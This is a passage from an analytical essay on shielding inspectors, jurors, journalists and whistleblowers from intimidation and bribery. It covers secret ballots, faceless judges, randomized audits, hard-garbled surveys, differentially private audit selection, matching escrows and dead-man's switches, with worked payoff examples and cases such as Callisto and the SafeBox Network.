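No voting system can hide what the result reveals. Juels and colleagues give the example of a coercer who knows that everyone except his target will vote Republican. If one Democratic vote turns up, he knows whose it is. Secrecy therefore depends on his being unsure how other people will vote, and a panel of inspectors has far fewer votes for him to be unsure about than a national election.

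Even if the manager can't tell who defied him, he can threaten to punish everyone, as an employer in one of Schelling's examples punishes all employees for what one of them did. Suppose he threatens to hurt every member of a panel if a majority votes against the plant. As before, each inspector loses 30 by voting falsely to clear the plant. She thinks each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, so her vote affects her safety only if the others are evenly split.

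| Size of panel | Chance that her vote decides the result | Threat needed to make her give in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30 |
| 5 | 37.5% | 80 |
| 101 | 8% | about 377 |

A secret vote does little to protect a panel of five, because the manager can overcome it with a threat less than three times as large. With 101 voters, he would need a much larger threat and would have to attack all of them if it failed, so the threat is hard to believe. A secret vote doesn't protect a lone inspector, because the agency's decision to fine the plant reveals how she voted.

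### People who doubt the secrecy

Secrecy does not help a voter who doesn't believe in it. *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2012) reports that 25% of people surveyed around the 2008 American presidential election did not believe their ballot choices stayed secret. Members of union households who doubted ballot secrecy were more likely to vote Democratic, as unions generally wanted, than those who trusted it. The corresponding pattern among party supporters was not statistically significant. Doubters may also differ from other voters in ways the survey missed, so this is only modest evidence that people who feel watched vote as others expect.

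In *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy*, Dowling, Doherty and colleagues (2019) asked similar questions of 2,876 Americans in December 2010. Only 12% said their choices were not kept secret, but 36% thought politicians, union officials or their employers could find out without much difficulty. Some voters remembered writing their names on their ballots. People who had never voted doubted ballot secrecy more than those who had.

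Experimental evidence suggests that such doubts affect behaviour. Before the 2010 election, Gerber, Huber and colleagues sent registered voters letters explaining how the law protects ballot secrecy (*Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?*). The letters raised turnout among people with no record of voting, but not among those who had voted before. The experiment measured whether people voted rather than whom they voted for, and the new voters may have feared embarrassment more than punishment.

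A threatener can take advantage of these doubts. If inspectors aren't sure their votes are secret, the manager can tell them he has a friend in the agency who will show him the ballots.

### Faceless judges

Hiding a verifier's name can protect her even when her decision is public. Between 1991 and 1999, Colombia tried drug-trafficking and terrorism cases before "faceless judges", who sat behind one-way glass and spoke through devices that disguised their voices. Peru used faceless judges in terrorism and treason cases from 1992 to 1997.

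The names did not always stay hidden. In September 1992, gunmen in Medellín killed Myriam Rocío Vélez, a faceless judge who was handling a case against Pablo Escobar over the murder of a newspaper editor. A judge's colleagues, clerks and bodyguards know what she is working on, and any one of them could tell a cartel.

It is hard to tell how many lives anonymity saved in Colombia. Escobar surrendered in June 1991, a few months after the system began, when the country banned the extradition of its citizens. He escaped the next year, and police killed him in December 1993. Attacks on judges would probably have fallen after his death even if their names had been public, so simply comparing murders before and after the reform would not show how many lives anonymity saved.

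International bodies ruled against the Peruvian courts. In *Polay Campos v. Peru* (1997), the UN Human Rights Committee found that a system of faceless judges guaranteed neither independence nor impartiality, since serving soldiers could be among the judges. In *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights objected that defendants who did not know their judges' identities could not assess whether those judges were competent to try the case. Such defendants would also struggle to have a judge removed for a conflict of interest, such as being a business rival.

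Peru later pardoned hundreds of people it had wrongly imprisoned on terrorism charges. Its courts had also severely restricted defence lawyers, so anonymity was probably only one reason for these mistakes.

### The juror who gave himself away

American courts have used anonymous juries since the 1977 trial of the drug dealer Leroy "Nicky" Barnes in New York. The defendant still knows who the judge is, so part of the objection to faceless courts doesn't apply. But jurors who learn that the court is hiding their names may conclude that the defendant is dangerous, so judges often give them a more neutral reason, such as protecting them from reporters.

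The jury that acquitted the Mafia boss John Gotti in 1987 was anonymous, but one juror, George Pape, had a friend with Mafia connections. Through that friend, Pape sold his vote to Gotti's associates for $60,000. Federal juries must be unanimous, so if Gotti had been convicted, his associates would have known that Pape had voted to convict and broken the deal.

Anonymity is better at stopping threats than bribes because a juror who fears threats has reason to stay hidden, while one who wants a bribe can reveal who he is. Higher rewards for honest reports work better against bribes than against threats. A secret ballot can work against both because a voter who reveals his name still can't prove how he voted. This protection is weak on a jury, where one vote can decide the result.

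### Mill's objection

John Stuart Mill thought secrecy made people less responsible. Theuns (2017), in *Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and the Secret Ballot*, contrasts him with Bentham, who supported the secret ballot. Mill thought a voter holds power in trust for other people and should use it where they can see and criticise him. He compared the vote to a juror's verdict, which should not depend on the juror's personal wishes. In 1861 he wrote that landlords and employers had lost much of their power over voters, and that voters' own selfishness had become the greater danger.

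One reply is that an open vote exposes a tenant to his landlord as well as to his fellow citizens, and the landlord can do him more harm. Chile's elections in the 1950s suggest that in some places this danger lasted much longer than Mill thought it had in Britain. Theuns also argues that distinguishing vote-buying from voters' dependence on others strengthens the case for secrecy. A voter can refuse a bribe, but a tenant who would lose his home has much less choice.

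However, open voting can help people resist intimidation together. Theuns cites an argument by the Chartists, a British working-class movement of the 1830s and 1840s, that open voting lets the oppressed identify their allies. Similarly, inspectors may find it easier to refuse to sign false reports if they can see their colleagues refusing too.

Mill's objection applies more strongly to an inspector than to an ordinary voter, because an inspector plainly does her job on behalf of others. If nobody knows who she is, residents can't notice that she has cleared every plant her cousin owns. The owner of a plant she wrongly accuses of dumping can't point to her earlier mistakes. If a plant's owner has bribed her, journalists don't know whose finances to look into.

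The agency can reduce these problems by hiding the inspector's name from the plant while keeping a record of it. It can then send a second inspector to a random sample of sites and discipline the first if her reports turn out to be false. But the manager can try to bribe or threaten whoever keeps the records. The agency also has to be willing to discipline the inspector, and outsiders will find it hard to check whether it does.

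As another compromise, Schelling suggested rotating watchmen and police officers or assigning them in random pairs. If the agency chooses an inspector on the morning of the visit, the manager doesn't know beforehand whom to bribe or threaten. Everyone can find out afterwards who she was, which keeps her accountable but doesn't protect her from a manager who wants revenge.

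## How can a verifier report without the report being traceable?

Keeping the report secret doesn't protect a lone inspector, because the manager can guess what she wrote when investigators arrive a week after her visit. He can tell her that he will burn her car if they ever come, and if she believes him, she files a clean report.

The agency can't tell whether an inspector reported a plant as clean because it is clean or because she was threatened. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) give the example of eBay's early ratings, where 99.1% of feedback was positive. They argue that threats of retaliation had made the ratings almost uninformative. They propose that the agency sometimes investigate plants the inspector has reported as clean, so that an investigation doesn't prove she complained.

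### Investigating plants that nobody has reported

In the model, the agency first commits to investigating with probability σ₁ after an adverse report and σ₀ after a clean one. The manager then decides whether to dump solvent, and privately tells the inspector how badly he will hurt her if the agency investigates. She sees whether he dumps, then files her report. He never sees the report, so his retaliation can depend only on whether the agency investigates.

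The ratio λ = σ₁/σ₀ measures how strongly an investigation suggests that the verifier filed an adverse report. If λ is 100, an investigation is a hundred times as likely after an adverse report as after a clean one.

In one of the paper's examples, dumping is worth 5 to the manager. An investigation costs him 10 if he has dumped and nothing if he hasn't, and doing the inspector a harm of *r* costs him 20*r*. If the plant is dumping, an investigation is worth 4 to her when she has reported it and 1 when she hasn't. If the plant is clean, an investigation costs her 2. She therefore reports dumping when

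σ₁(4 − *r*) ≥ σ₀(1 − *r*),

and the smallest threat that silences her is *r* = (4λ − 1)/(λ − 1). This falls towards 4 as λ rises.

If she obeys, the agency still investigates with probability σ₀. The manager then loses 10 and must also punish her, because he can't tell that she obeyed. On average, he loses σ₀(10 + 20*r*) if he silences her and 10σ₁ if he lets her report. He prefers to silence her when 10λ exceeds 10 + 20*r*. Putting in the formula for *r* gives λ² − 10λ + 3 > 0, so the critical ratio is 5 + √22, or about 9.69.

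The agency wants to stop the dumping while investigating as few clean plants as possible. For dumping to be unprofitable when she reports it, σ₁ has to be at least one half. For the manager not to silence her instead, σ₀ has to be one half divided by 9.69, or about 5.2%.

| Chance of investigation after an adverse report | After a clean report | Smallest threat that silences her | Manager's gain if he dumps and she reports it | His gain if he dumps and silences her |
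|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.00 | −5 | 5 |
| 100% | 1% | 4.03 | −5 | 4.09 |
| 100% | 5.2% | 4.16 | −5 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 5.2% | 4.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 5.4% | 4.17 | −5 | 0 |

Even if the agency follows up every adverse report and 1% of clean ones, the manager can silence the inspector and still keep 4.09 of the 5. In the third row, where the agency investigates 5.2% of clean reports, following up all adverse reports instead of half makes dumping profitable again. An investigation is then better evidence that the inspector filed an adverse report, so a smaller threat is enough to silence the inspector.

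The last row shows that the agency can fix this by investigating 5.4% of clean reports instead of 5.2%. That seems a small increase if it means the agency doesn't have to ignore any complaints. Chassang and Padró i Miquel note that a government that ignored some complaints might seem to be protecting the culprits.

The best policy does not hide the inspector's report very well. If the manager initially thought she was equally likely to report him or keep quiet, the arrival of investigators would make him 91% sure that she had reported him. She is safe because threatening her would cost him too much. He would have to do her a harm of 4.35, at a cost of 87, in 5.2% of the cases in which she obeyed. If a manager dumps anyway and then retaliates out of anger, the inspector he punishes will usually have reported him.

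The result also depends on how much retaliation costs him. If hurting her cost him 2*r* instead of 20*r*, the critical ratio would fall to about 2.3, and the agency would have to investigate 22% of clean reports to stop the dumping.

### When the manager can pay as well

The manager in this model can punish the inspector but can't pay her. Chassang and Padró i Miquel work out when he would choose not to reward her for an uneventful year even if he could. Let *p* be the smallest chance that he notices nothing after the agency has investigated, since some investigations come to nothing. He never pays for quiet if

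*p* × (the lowest cost to him of one more unit of reward) > (1 − *p*) × (the highest cost to him of one more unit of harm).

Suppose he cuts the reward for a quiet year by one unit and adds one unit to the punishment if he notices an investigation. The inspector is one unit worse off whatever happens, so she has as much reason to obey as before. But he saves a unit of reward in every quiet year and inflicts the extra harm only when he notices an investigation. If *p* is 0.9, he does better with threats as long as a unit of harm costs him less than nine times as much as a unit of reward. He might still pay her after good evidence of her silence, such as a leaked copy of her clean report.

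In the worked example he notices every investigation, so *p* is zero and this result doesn't apply. We can still compare the costs directly by letting him offer a reward that costs him exactly what it is worth to her. A unit of reward puts the same pressure on her as a unit of threatened harm.

| Chance of investigation after a clean report | Average cost of one unit of threat | Average cost of one unit of reward |
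|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 5.2% | 1.03 | 0.95 |

Random investigations therefore remove the threat's cost advantage. The manager has to carry out his threat against some inspectors who obeyed him, whereas he doesn't have to pay a bribe when investigators come. At 5.2%, the bribe is slightly cheaper than the threat. If the agency follows up half of adverse reports, he could promise the inspector 4.35, dump the solvent and still gain 0.36. The agency would then also need a defence against bribes, such as rewards for honest reports or closer monitoring of bank accounts.

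### Complaints about British company accounts

A change in British accounting oversight may show the effect of random investigations. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked the accounts of publicly owned companies, investigated only after credible complaints. It then began reviewing 180 to 270 companies a year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011.

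Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that auditors had been afraid to report their own clients. A client investigated under the old policy could assume that its auditor had complained, but under the new policy it might have been picked for a routine review.

They warn against treating this anecdote as a test, partly because European countries were adopting common accounting standards at the same time. The figures also don't show that auditors made the extra complaints. A more active panel may have attracted complaints from investors and others who had never been afraid to complain but had thought it useless.

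### What a fall in complaints means

Complaints are hard to interpret even if their number is accurate. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that if an agency keeps to a single policy, and that policy sometimes leads it to investigate after either kind of report, a given complaint rate is consistent with any level of wrongdoing, from none to universal. The agency can learn more by changing its policy and watching what happens.

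Suppose the agency investigates 10% of adverse reports and 5% of clean ones. With the payoffs above, the manager dumps and the inspector reports him, because a 10% risk is too small to deter him and silencing her isn't worth it to him. If the agency cuts the rate for clean reports to 1%, adverse reports stop because he silences her. They also stop if it instead raises the two rates to 50% and 25%, but then the reason is that he no longer dumps.

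The second change keeps the ratio at 2. The inspector's choice depends only on the ratio and on what the manager does, so a change in her report means he has changed his behaviour. The same reasoning works for many plants. If complaints fall from 40% of plants to 10% when the agency scales up both probabilities together, at least 30% of plants were dumping before and at least 30% are clean now. This holds even if some inspectors lie.

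Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise the agency to give inspectors enough deniability that they start to complain, and then to scale up investigations without changing the ratio. The agency has to give everyone time to adjust, because the method compares behavior after people have settled into each policy. If managers have not yet reacted, the complaint rate stays the same and the agency learns nothing about dumping.

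### What it costs honest plants

If the policy works, every plant that the agency investigates is innocent. With σ₀ at 5.2% and one report per plant each year, the agency would investigate about 52 of every 1,000 clean plants annually. In the example, these investigations cost the plants nothing, but a real one may stop production or worry customers.

It can even give a plant a reason to start dumping. Suppose that an investigation costs a clean plant 4.5 and a dumping plant 10, that dumping is still worth 5, and that the agency follows up 60% of adverse reports.

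| Chance of investigation after a clean report | Average result for a clean plant | Average result for a dumping plant that the inspector reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.45 | −1 |
| 30% | −1.35 | −1 |

More random investigations can lead to more dumping. Raising the rate from 10% to 30% makes honesty more expensive for the plant but leaves the cost of dumping unchanged, so the plant starts to dump.

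Deniability also protects inspectors who lie, because the agency can't give it only to honest ones. Suppose an inspector gains 2 from any investigation of a clean plant, perhaps because her brother owns a competitor, and the plant loses 2 from each investigation. The honest manager could stop her false complaint by threatening her with a harm of 2, but he would lose 40 whenever investigators came, so the threat is worth making only if λ is at least 21. He therefore silences her when λ is 100 but puts up with her when it is 9.69.

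### Adding the noise before anyone reads the report

The agency will be tempted to drop its random investigations once it believes that plants have stopped dumping, much like the election authority that saves money by skipping ballot privacy. To make the policy easier to keep to, Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the randomness when the inspector files her report. In this method, called hard garbling, a machine could record every "yes, there is a problem" as a complaint and turn a random share of "no" answers into complaints. The agency then investigates every recorded complaint without knowing which are real. If the machine flips 20% of "no" answers and 28% of the records are complaints, the agency can still work out that about (28 − 20)/80, or 10%, of inspectors meant to complain.

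In an older method, randomised response, the person answering does the randomising. The statistician Stanley Warner introduced the technique in 1965. In one version, the respondent rolls a die in private. If it shows 1 or 2, she says "yes" regardless of the truth, and otherwise she answers honestly. But a frightened person can say "no" even when she rolls a 1 or 2. If many people do this, a "yes" becomes stronger evidence of a real complaint, which gives others a reason to do the same. In the end only people with a real complaint say "yes", so the answer exposes them.

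Chassang and Zehnder (2024) show in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that randomised response is therefore, in theory, no better than asking directly. Hard garbling keeps working because the person answering can't switch it off, much as a compulsory secret ballot protects voters by leaving them no way to prove how they voted. Hard garbling also did better than direct questions in their laboratory experiments. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), they report that players behaved as the theory predicts only once they could learn from other people's results. Randomised response may thus work in a single survey of strangers but fail in a company that asks the same people every year.

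### Harassment in two garment factories

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested hard garbling on workers at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They asked some workers directly and told the others that the system would record every "yes" as a "yes" and some "no" answers as "yes", so that at least one answer in five would be a "yes".

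| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The increases exclude the answers that the system flipped. Two other methods, chatting with workers to build trust and not asking for their team or supervisor's name, had no clear effect on their own.

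Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 5.7% of workers in the garbled surveys meant to report physical harassment. Because the surveys changed one "no" in five to "yes", about 25% of the recorded answers would be "yes". A supervisor who saw a "yes" could therefore be only 23% sure that the worker had complained, whereas he could be certain if interviewers had asked directly.

Of the workers, 91% answered both test questions about the method correctly, though some may have misunderstood it, since they had fewer than seven years of schooling on average. When the researchers counted everyone who had made a mistake as a "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

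Workers may also have responded to the script's general assurance that it was "safe to report an issue". To check this, Boudreau and colleagues asked everyone a fourth sensitive question directly, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave. Workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say "yes" to it, so they do not seem to have become more trusting in general. The researchers accept that this doesn't settle the question, and suggest using the same script with only one forced "yes" in a hundred. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, a follow-up trial in the AEA RCT Registry, is designed to compare higher and lower rates of garbling in several factories.

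This is the best evidence that deniability makes frightened people more willing to report. It is weaker evidence of what happens when an organisation acts on the reports, because the manufacturer's senior managers received only overall figures. No supervisor faced an investigation because of a recorded "yes", so workers had little to gain by lying. Boudreau and colleagues think that a recorded "yes" could justify sending a supervisor on a training course or reviewing him more closely, but not dismissing him.

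Dismissing supervisors would have been difficult here anyway, because the researchers estimated that 72% of teams included someone whose supervisor had threatened them and 40% included someone whose supervisor had sexually harassed them. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* says the researchers advised the company to try to change its managers' behaviour. A team with one worker who reported sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of having a second. If the company had acted on an ordinary complaint, most of these workers would therefore have been the only possible suspect.

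The researchers fixed the number of flips in advance at two in every ten answers, which made the figures more precise but gave up some protection. Anyone who knew this and saw three "yes" records in a group of ten could conclude that at least one person had really complained. If the system had flipped each answer independently, the third "yes" could have been due to chance.

### When the audited organisation sees every audit

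An organisation can learn more from watching a regulator for years than from a single investigation. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study an auditor who receives confidential reports about several organisations and picks one organisation to audit in each round. They are particularly concerned with AI developers, whose employees may notice a danger before any regulator does. In their model, an organisation trying to detect a report knows the auditor's method, sees every choice of target, and may know about every other report.

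Their standard comes from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published results reveal about one person. Adding or removing a single report may change the probability of any set of audit sequences by at most δ. If δ is 0.1 and the organisation starts with even odds that an employee reported it, watching the audits lets it guess correctly at most 55% of the time.

This standard is much stricter than the policy that deters the chemical plant, under which an adverse report raises the chance of an investigation by about 45 percentage points, from 5.2% to 50%. With δ at 0.1, one report can raise it by at most 10 points. A lone inspector's report therefore can't be both well hidden in this sense and very likely to trigger an investigation. But the stricter standard protects her from a manager who retaliates without weighing the consequences, because he learns so little about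 what she did.

Richter and Kusner show that randomised response works badly under this standard. Here the auditor does the randomising, so frightened people disobeying the die is no longer the problem. Suppose there are 20 organisations. With some probability the auditor ignores the reports and audits an organisation at random; otherwise he audits the one with the most reports. Before any reports arrive, each organisation has a 5% chance of an audit. If one report may raise that chance to at most 15%, the auditor has to ignore the reports at least 89% of the time, and he is just as likely to ignore a thousand reports as one.

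They propose adding noise to the number of reports instead:

1. The auditor keeps a running count for each organisation of the reports since its last audit.
2. In each round he adds random noise to every count and audits the organisation with the highest result.
3. He then resets that organisation's count and starts it again with fresh noise.

A report stays in the count until the next audit, so if the noise were independent in each round, an observer could average it out. The method avoids this by reusing earlier noise in a fixed pattern. The required noise scale grows only with √log *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. With δ at 0.1, increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 raises the noise scale from 6.3 to 7.2.

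Many reports can now outweigh the noise. By Richter and Kusner's formulas, with two organisations, δ at 0.1 and 100 rounds since either was audited, the auditor picks the one with more reports 53% of the time if the lead is one report, 71% if it is 8, and 99% if it is 32. With randomised response, the figure can't exceed 60%, however large the lead. In their simulations, the new method's results stayed close to those of an auditor who always picked the organisation with the most reports.

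The method is therefore better suited to a large company where dozens of employees may see the same problem than to a plant with one inspector. Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits to test it on. They also assume that the auditor keeps the reports themselves secret, and their guarantee weakens as a person files more reports, so five from one employee can reveal up to five times as much as one. The guarantee also covers only the choice of whom to audit. If the auditors go straight to a pipe that only one employee has ever inspected, the manager will know who reported it.

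## Do escrows and dead-man's switches protect a verifier?

An inspector whose evidence identifies her can still arrange for its release, whatever the manager does to her. She can leave it with an escrow agent, who releases it when a specified event happens, or set up a dead-man's switch, which releases it unless she regularly signals it not to.

### Who can stop the release

Suppose the inspector has proof that the plant is dumping solvent and plans to publish it in a month. The plant would lose 100 if she published it and 5 if the manager harmed her. If she has the only copy, the manager can have her killed, and the plant loses 5 instead of 100. Or he can threaten her family, and the plant loses nothing if she keeps quiet.

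She can protect the evidence in four ways, which differ in who can stop its release:

- *Fixed date*: the evidence comes out on 1 June, and she gives up the power to cancel. Nobody can stop it.
- *Escrow with a stated event*: an agent releases the evidence if, say, she dies or disappears. The agent can stop the release, and so can anyone who can prevent the event.
- *Matching escrow*: an agent holds her report until a second person reports the same plant. The agent can stop the release, and so can anyone who keeps the second person quiet.
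- *Dead-man's switch*: the evidence comes out unless she logs in every week. She can stop it by continuing to log in.

The table gives the plant's payoff, assuming that the verifier would publish the evidence herself if she had only an escrow for her death, that a second report has a 15% chance of arriving, and that she can't withdraw from the matching escrow.

| Arrangement | The manager leaves her alone | He kills her | He orders her to stop the release, and she tries to obey |
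|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | −5 | 0 |
| Fixed date | −100 | −105 | −100 |
| Escrow released on her death | −100 | −105 | 0 |
| Matching escrow | −15 | −20 | −15 |
| Dead-man's switch | −100 | −105 | 0 |

All four arrangements make killing her pointless, provided the manager knows about them in advance. But his order still works against a dead-man's switch, because she can keep logging in, and against an escrow that releases the evidence when she dies, because she can stay alive and say nothing. It fails against the other two because she has no way to obey it, although with the matching escrow the evidence will probably never come out.

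The verifier can also arrange for her evidence to be released if she obeys the threat. If her agent has to release it whenever the agency clears the plant, signing a false clean report triggers the release. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) gives an example from an addiction clinic in Denver, where patients could write letters confessing to their drug use. The clinic kept each letter in a safe and sent it if a random test found cocaine. A doctor might address his letter to the state medical board.

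Even after a release that nobody could stop, the manager can order the inspector to say she made up the evidence. She should therefore deposit the laboratory's own certificate as well as her account of what she saw.

### Safe but silent

A dead-man's switch may make it easier for the inspector to give in. Without one, she might refuse the manager because she expects him to kill her later anyway to keep her quiet. With one, killing her would cost him 105, so she can believe his promise to leave her alone. If she gives in, he saves 100, she is safe, and the plant keeps polluting the river.

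Ayres and Unkovic mention a fictional dead-man's switch in Frederick Forsyth's novel *The Day of the Jackal*. A man who makes a gun for an assassin leaves a letter for others to open if he doesn't come home alive. The letter gives the assassin a reason to spare him, but it doesn't protect the assassin's target.

### Threats that come before the evidence

None of the four arrangements helps if the manager calls before the inspector has taken a sample. He can order her not to take one, which leaves nothing to release. A good escrow even gives him a reason to call earlier, because he knows that threatening her later would be useless.

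The agency can make this harder by publishing a result for every plant each month, including "no sample taken", so that people notice a gap. The inspector can also deposit a recording of the threat. Forbidden Stories' *SafeBox Network*, an escrow for journalists, similarly asks members to document any new threats along with their work. But the inspector may not dare to do this if the manager has also threatened to hurt her for recording him.

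### Waiting for a second report

Ayres and Unkovic proposed matching escrows mainly for sexual harassment. A victim may be willing to complain if others do, but not to go first, because a lone accuser is easier to discredit and bears all of the retaliation. With an escrow, she knows the authorities will hear from at least two people or from nobody. She doesn't know whether hers is the first allegation. Unless accusers are working together, later ones can't copy earlier allegations, because they haven't seen them.

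To see when this would lead to more investigations, Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university in which some professors harass between one and four students. Without an escrow, each victim has a 10% chance of complaining directly. With an escrow, 5% of those who would have complained directly use it instead, as do 15% of those who would have stayed silent. This gives each victim a 9.5% chance of complaining directly, a 14% chance of using the escrow and a 76.5% chance of staying silent.

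A professor who has harassed two students escapes investigation if both stay silent (58.5%) or if one uses the escrow and the other stays silent (21.4%), which leaves a 20.1% chance of investigation.

| Students harassed | Chance of investigation without an escrow | With an escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% |

The escrow raises the average chance from 27.3% to 31.2%, but it slightly helps professors who harass only one student. About 74% of deposits are never matched, and requiring three allegations instead of two raises this to 97%. If 70% of victims would complain directly without an escrow, it does slightly more harm than good, because it diverts some of them from doing so. Ayres and Unkovic got their inputs by informally asking professors and students, so the simulation is a better guide to when an escrow helps than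 to how much.

Callisto, an American non-profit, has put the idea into practice for survivors of sexual assault at universities. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, 10,506 people had visited its campus websites since their launch, or 9.1% of the undergraduates with access. That year, users sent 13.7% of completed records to their university and entered 30.1% into the matching escrow. Of the records in the escrow, 10% had been matched since 2015, and the rate was 15% for those entered that year.

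Survivors who visited the websites were also six times as likely to report their assault as those who did not. But people who look up a reporting website were probably already more likely to report, so the website may have caused only part of the difference. Callisto doesn't say how many matches its percentages are based on.

In October 2023 Callisto opened a new version, Callisto Vault, to anyone with an American university email address. A match now goes to a legal counsellor, who contacts each survivor separately, and the university hears nothing unless they decide to report. Callisto says that 15% of entries in a two-year pilot had a match, some between survivors on different coasts.

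In a statement Callisto published during a fundraising appeal, one student said she had wanted to report her former partner for nearly two years but couldn't face doing it alone. She made an entry after the national launch and had a match within months, and several students then brought a joint complaint. Her account may not be typical, given that it was published during an appeal, but it is what the theory predicts.

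A matching escrow is less useful to a verifier who works alone, because nobody else can match her report. If two inspectors visit the plant, the manager can block the release by frightening just one of them. An escrow would also have found few matches in the Bangladeshi garment factories, because workers who reported sexual harassment seldom had a teammate who also reported it.

The accused can also use the escrow to find out whether anyone has reported him. The manager could file a false report about his own plant and see whether it matched. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) report that assailants often enter their own social media names into Callisto's system, so a counsellor checks each report before putting survivors in touch. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes a system in which each person chooses how many matching allegations she wants before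 anyone sees hers. A cautious inspector could ask for four, so the manager would need more false reports to expose her. But she would also need more colleagues who had seen the dumping to report it too.

### The journalists' escrow

The SafeBox Network is an escrow for journalists whose work puts them in danger. Forbidden Stories, a French non-profit, created it in 2022. Members upload their documents, a description of the threats against them and instructions for continuing the work. Forbidden Stories' *What is the SafeBox Network?* says more than a hundred journalists and newsrooms have joined.

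Forbidden Stories acts only if someone imprisons, abducts or murders a member of its network, according to its *SafeBox Network FAQ*. It then reviews the member's files and decides whether an investigation is "feasible and relevant" before bringing in other news organisations. A member who drops a story because someone has threatened her children does not trigger the escrow.

This discretion also weakens the deterrent. Suppose the losses are the same as for the chemical plant, and a journalist will certainly publish if nobody stops her. Her enemy loses 100 if he leaves her alone. If he kills her and others publish with probability *q*, he loses 5 + 100*q* on average. He is therefore better off killing her unless he thinks *q* is above 95%.

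Forbidden Stories replies that a murder turns a local story into an international one. If the killer would lose 300 from worldwide publication, *q* only has to exceed about 32%. This is why publicity matters so much to the network. Forbidden Stories says that 75% of members have announced their membership, and it keeps a public directory so that people can check. The investigative newsroom Africa Uncensored announced its membership in *Safeguarding the Truth* (2025).

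It is hard to tell whether the network has prevented any attacks. Forbidden Stories says that deterrence is "difficult to measure", but that several journalists felt less pressure after it supported them publicly. Comparing attacks on public and secret members would not show whether membership deters attacks, because the journalists in most danger may be the most likely to make their membership public.

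### Rafael Moreno

Rafael Moreno, a Colombian journalist, investigated mining companies and the misuse of public money in the department of Córdoba. In July 2022 he found a bullet and a threatening note on his motorcycle, according to Rappler. That month he told his enemies in a live Facebook video that they could kill him but would not silence him.

He contacted Forbidden Stories nine days before his death, VOA reported, and began to share his files. On 16 October a gunman shot him dead in Montelíbano. A week later, 30 journalists agreed to finish his work, and 32 news organisations published the results on 18 April 2023 (Richard, 2023, *You can kill me, but you won't silence me*).

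The killers probably didn't know about the arrangement. Moreno had made his video about three months before he contacted Forbidden Stories, so the video gave them no reason to think anyone else had his files. Laurent Richard, the founder of Forbidden Stories, names three other members who announced that they had joined for their own safety, but does not say that Moreno made such an announcement. The network was also less than a year old.

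Moreno was therefore in much the same position as Frederick Deland, the cashier whose robbers didn't know about the time lock. Moreno's evidence survived, but it could not protect him. We can't tell from his death whether killers would have spared a journalist they knew was a member. Even then, they might have wanted revenge or to frighten other reporters. No one had been arrested when VOA reported on the case, so the killers' motive was still unclear.

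### Insurance files and blackmail

Leakers sometimes distribute an encrypted "insurance" file and hold back the key. Anyone can download a copy, so seizing the leaker's computer does not remove the evidence. Unlike with Moreno's deposit, everyone can see that the file exists, but they can't see what is in it. A file of random numbers would look the same, so a leaker can bluff.

The key remains a weak point. If the only person who has it dies without passing it on, the file stays locked for good. WikiLeaks has published encrypted files of this kind, and Gwern remarks in *Time-lock encryption* that one has to hope it kept backups of the key. If several people have the key, any of them can release it too early or be threatened into revealing it.

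Anyone who keeps an insurance file is also making a threat to publish it unless they are left alone. A journalist can defend this well if she intends to publish anyway and only wants to survive until then. An inspector has a weaker defence because her job is to report the dumping, and evidence she holds back for her own protection doesn't help protect the river.

A corrupt inspector could also start charging for her silence, like Shavell and Spier's blackmailer. If a switch needs a signal every week to prevent release, she can demand payment for each signal. A fixed release date leaves her nothing to sell, so the agency should prefer one even if nobody is threatening its inspectors.

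### Accidents and other people's names

A dead-man's switch can go off by accident. If the inspector has a 1% chance of missing each weekly signal, through illness or a lost password, she has a 41% chance of missing at least one in a year. Requiring two missed signals in a row cuts this to about half a percent if the misses are unrelated. But two weeks in hospital could make her miss both, and the extra week gives the manager more time after an abduction.

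A dead-man's switch can also put the inspector in danger from people who want the evidence released. Suppose a competitor would gain 20 if the plant got into trouble, and killing her would cost him 5. Without the switch, he has no reason to harm her. With it, killing her releases the evidence and leaves him 15 better off. He would gain nothing by killing her if the evidence were coming out on a fixed date anyway.

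Some systems use better proof of death. *On the Heritage of Crypto Assets* (2022) describes one that would use official death registers, and raises the objection that criminals could hack a register or bribe the staff who maintain it.

Releasing the file can also endanger people named in it. Two workers at the plant may have shown the inspector the pipe, and the manager could take revenge on them once the file is public. The inspector can remove their names before depositing the file, or have it sent only to the agency. *On the Heritage of Crypto Assets* also describes Sarcophagus, a dead-man's switch that uses two layers of encryption to limit who can read a file. The user pays key holders, called "archaeologists", to remove the outer layer if she misses a deadline. Only the recipient she has chosen can remove the inner layer, so the archaeologists can't read the file.

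Forbidden Stories handles the problem by having journalists review the material first. That is probably safer for the workers, but it takes time and leaves someone the manager can pressure.

### Pressure on the agent

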